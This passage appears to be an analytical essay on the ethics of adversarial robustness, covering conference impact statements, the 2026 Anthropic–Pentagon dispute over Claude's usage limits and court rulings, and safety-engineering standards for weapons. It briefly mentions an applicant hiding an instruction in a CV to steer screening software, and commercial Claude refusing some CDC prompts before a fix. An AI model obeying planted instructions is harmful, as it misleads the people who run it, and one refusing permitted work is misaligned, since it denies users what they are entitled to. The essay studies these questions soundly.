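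Of the 88 statements, 62 contained the assumption that robustness is good whatever the system is for, 11 did not, and 15 were impossible to classify. The assumption that attackers are bad and defenders are good appeared in 38 statements, while 8 rejected it and 42 gave no indication either way. Military funding supported 32 of the 91 papers.

An impact statement is weak evidence of what its authors believe. The requirement to write one was new, and about two-thirds of the statements mainly repeated their own papers' conclusions. A researcher who had never thought about protesters could write the same statement as one who had and didn't care. Two of the four people who assessed the statements had also written the 2020 paper, so they were looking for a problem they had already described.

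### When an attack harms the people a system serves

The researchers who named a use for their work mostly chose self-driving cars or healthcare, where it is reasonable to assume that attackers are bad. Someone who puts a misleading sticker on a stop sign endangers passengers and pedestrians, who all want the car to read the sign correctly. The 2020 argument applies best when the attacker tries to escape something the system would do to her, has no fair way to object, and does little harm to anyone else.

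Many cases meet only some of these conditions. A job applicant who hides an instruction in her CV may have no other way to challenge a bad screening program, but if she succeeds, she may take an interview from someone more suitable. Membership inference could help a woman trace her photo, but an employer could also use it to learn that an applicant had taken part in a study of psychiatric patients. A defence against it would protect the patients' privacy as well as the company's secrets.

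Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by working only on harmless defences. Albert and colleagues quote a NeurIPS paper which states that no technique for improving robustness "can be applied only to positive-impact applications". A method that helps a car recognise a partly hidden pedestrian might also help a camera recognise a partly hidden face. Even robustness against accidents can have mixed effects. Facial recognition that works better in poor light could prevent a wrongful arrest, but it could also make people easier to track.

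Controlling how governments use facial recognition makes more sense than hoping it stays weak. A mask that defeats the software today may fail after the next update, and nobody will warn the protester wearing it. Several American cities have given people firmer protection by banning local police from using the technology.

### A supplier's limits on an army

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was a powerful operator that objected to restrictions on its own use of AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance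 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat it as essential to national security.

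Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, one of which defines such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

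### Would a perfect model settle the argument?

Anthropic gave two kinds of reasons for its limits. One was that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei told the Pentagon this, and said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. The other was that some uses are wrong. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and in a January essay Amodei called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies.

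If a model never made mistakes, the objection that autonomous weapons are unreliable would disappear, but the objection to mass surveillance would become stronger. A government that could accurately track every American would have more control over them than one whose software kept confusing people. Anthropic did also raise a reliability concern about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information than its user intended. But it also worried that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, and better accuracy wouldn't solve that problem.

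Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons were perfectly reliable. One is that a human should take responsibility for each decision to kill. Another is that a perfectly obedient drone force would fire on a peaceful crowd if ordered to, whereas soldiers might refuse.

The reliability argument is easier to make to a general, but it may only work for a while. If Claude's error rate were Anthropic's only reason for the limit, the company would have to drop it once Claude passed a suitable test. The Pentagon could also fairly ask to run the test itself. Such a test would be hard to design because war combines distribution shift with deliberate attack. An enemy can disguise vehicles, jam sensors or dress fighters as civilians, and will look for tricks that weren't covered in the system's training.

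### Who should set the terms of use?

The government's best argument is about accountability, and it applies however reliable Claude is. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can withhold money from the Pentagon, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. Trump said that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is right, a commander under attack might have to wait for a company's answer. The problem would be worse if a dozen suppliers each had their own rules.

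According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them. A government can reasonably promise something to the public but refuse to promise it to a supplier. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit when the law is out of date, and the officials who want to use a system also help interpret the law.

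The argument from elected authority supports buying from another vendor more than it supports punishing Anthropic. Hegseth told the company he had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. Michael answers that the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons. He told CNBC in November that if they can't use Claude for that work, Anthropic is a risk to the supply chain (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He said Anthropic prohibited "weapons development" and battlefield management, which is broader than the two limits in the court record.

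### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, one case for each procurement law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law. The two prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

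In April, the Washington court had already refused to suspend the designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

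Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading better fits the ordinary idea of sabotage, since a saboteur wouldn't normally announce the restriction during contract negotiations.

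The two rulings partly concern different risks. Anthropic can't change a copy that the Pentagon already runs, but it could train the next model to refuse more requests. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon's tests could catch refusals like these before a model goes into use, but only if the testers try tasks that trigger them.

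In the Pentagon's threat model, the attacker is its own supplier. If a version of Claude refused to choose human targets however an officer phrased the request, Anthropic could call this a robust safeguard, while the Pentagon could call it a planted defect. They could agree on every result of the same test and still disagree about whether the model had passed.

Under the Washington ruling, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may use Claude. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

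Former security officials and Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, with arguments about America's lead in AI and Catholic teaching (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

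### How safe is safe enough for a weapon?

Neither court had to decide how reliable an autonomous weapon should be, but engineers have dealt with similar questions. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the likelihood and harm of accidents, and the public, through its representatives and regulators, should then decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

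Engineers can turn an accepted level of risk into a requirement for a safety system. One common scale has four safety integrity levels, each with a range for how often the system may fail when needed. The last column applies these rates to a hypothetical weapon that encounters 10,000 people it shouldn't attack.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failure rate | People wrongly attacked out of 10,000 |
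|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |

Khlaaf and Myers West don't set a limit for autonomous weapons because they want democratic institutions to set it. The developer would then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets the limit in a particular setting. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", keeping the terms of safety engineering while weakening their meaning. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a "robustness target" based on a safety case. In traditional practice, a safety case shows that a system meets a limit and is not used to set it. If a company writes the safety case and also uses it to choose the target, the company decides what standard its own system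 must meet.

They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In conventional cybersecurity, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects and responds to it. In AI, it often means prompting a model for harmful answers, which reveals little about whether the model can choose targets safely. General benchmarks have the same weakness. A model's score on a set of puzzles cannot replace the kind of certification used in aviation, where authorities check a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use.

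Israel's use of AI in Gaza is one of Khlaaf and Myers West's main examples. Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, even though such models are often inaccurate in Arabic. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that errors can accumulate when one system's output feeds another. If transcription, translation and identification were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only about 86% of the time.

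One reply is that failure rates describe the risk from faulty parts better than the risk from intelligent enemies. A valve that fails once in 10,000 uses doesn't start failing every time because someone has studied it, but a weapon might, much like the 12 defences that Nasr's team broke. AI researchers therefore had good reason to develop tests that older safety engineering lacked, although a military system needs both kinds of test.

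Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. The comparison with humans still matters, since soldiers also shoot the wrong people, but an average can hide how many errors happen together. A thousand drones running the same model might all misread a scene in the same way at once, which is unlikely with a thousand soldiers.

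Their evidence that the vocabulary has changed is stronger than their evidence that the change caused anyone to approve an unsafe weapon. Governments may have wanted to adopt AI quickly regardless of what companies meant by "safety". The Pentagon dispute also complicates their criticism of AI companies, since Anthropic gave unreliability as a reason to keep its model out of autonomous weapons, and the military objected. But under Starr's division of labour, Anthropic could have reported how often Claude fails in realistic tests, and Congress could have decided how often was too often. Instead, the company and the Pentagon argued over a limit that no legislature had set.

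### Who chose the threat model?

Anyone judging a robustness rule can identify the operator, the attacker and the person affected, then ask which of them chose the threat model. The examples below show typical answers.

| System | Operator | Attacker | Person affected | Who chose the threat model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi | Taxi company | Vandal with a sticker | Passengers and pedestrians | The manufacturer, subject to safety rules |
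| Facial recognition at a march | Police | Marcher in a mask | The same marcher | Police and their supplier |
| Recruitment program | Employer | Applicant who hides text in a CV | All applicants | The software company |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Pentagon | Anthropic, in the Pentagon's view | Soldiers, civilians and people whose data it analyses | The Pentagon |

A robustness rule needs the most scrutiny when the attackers are also the people the system affects, as at the march. A legislature should decide whether the police may scan the crowd before it requires the scanner to resist masks. It should also give marchers another way to object, such as a right to find out whether the police identified them and to have a court review the identification. In the taxi example, passengers and pedestrians mostly want the manufacturer to succeed, but they still need someone to check that it didn't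 ignore an attack because the defence was expensive.

The test can also identify people whom neither side of a dispute represents. Civilians in a foreign war zone can't vote for an American president or negotiate Anthropic's terms of use. International humanitarian law protects them. A robustness rule for weapons could include tests based on that law, such as measuring how often a weapon holds fire when a soldier surrenders in poor light.
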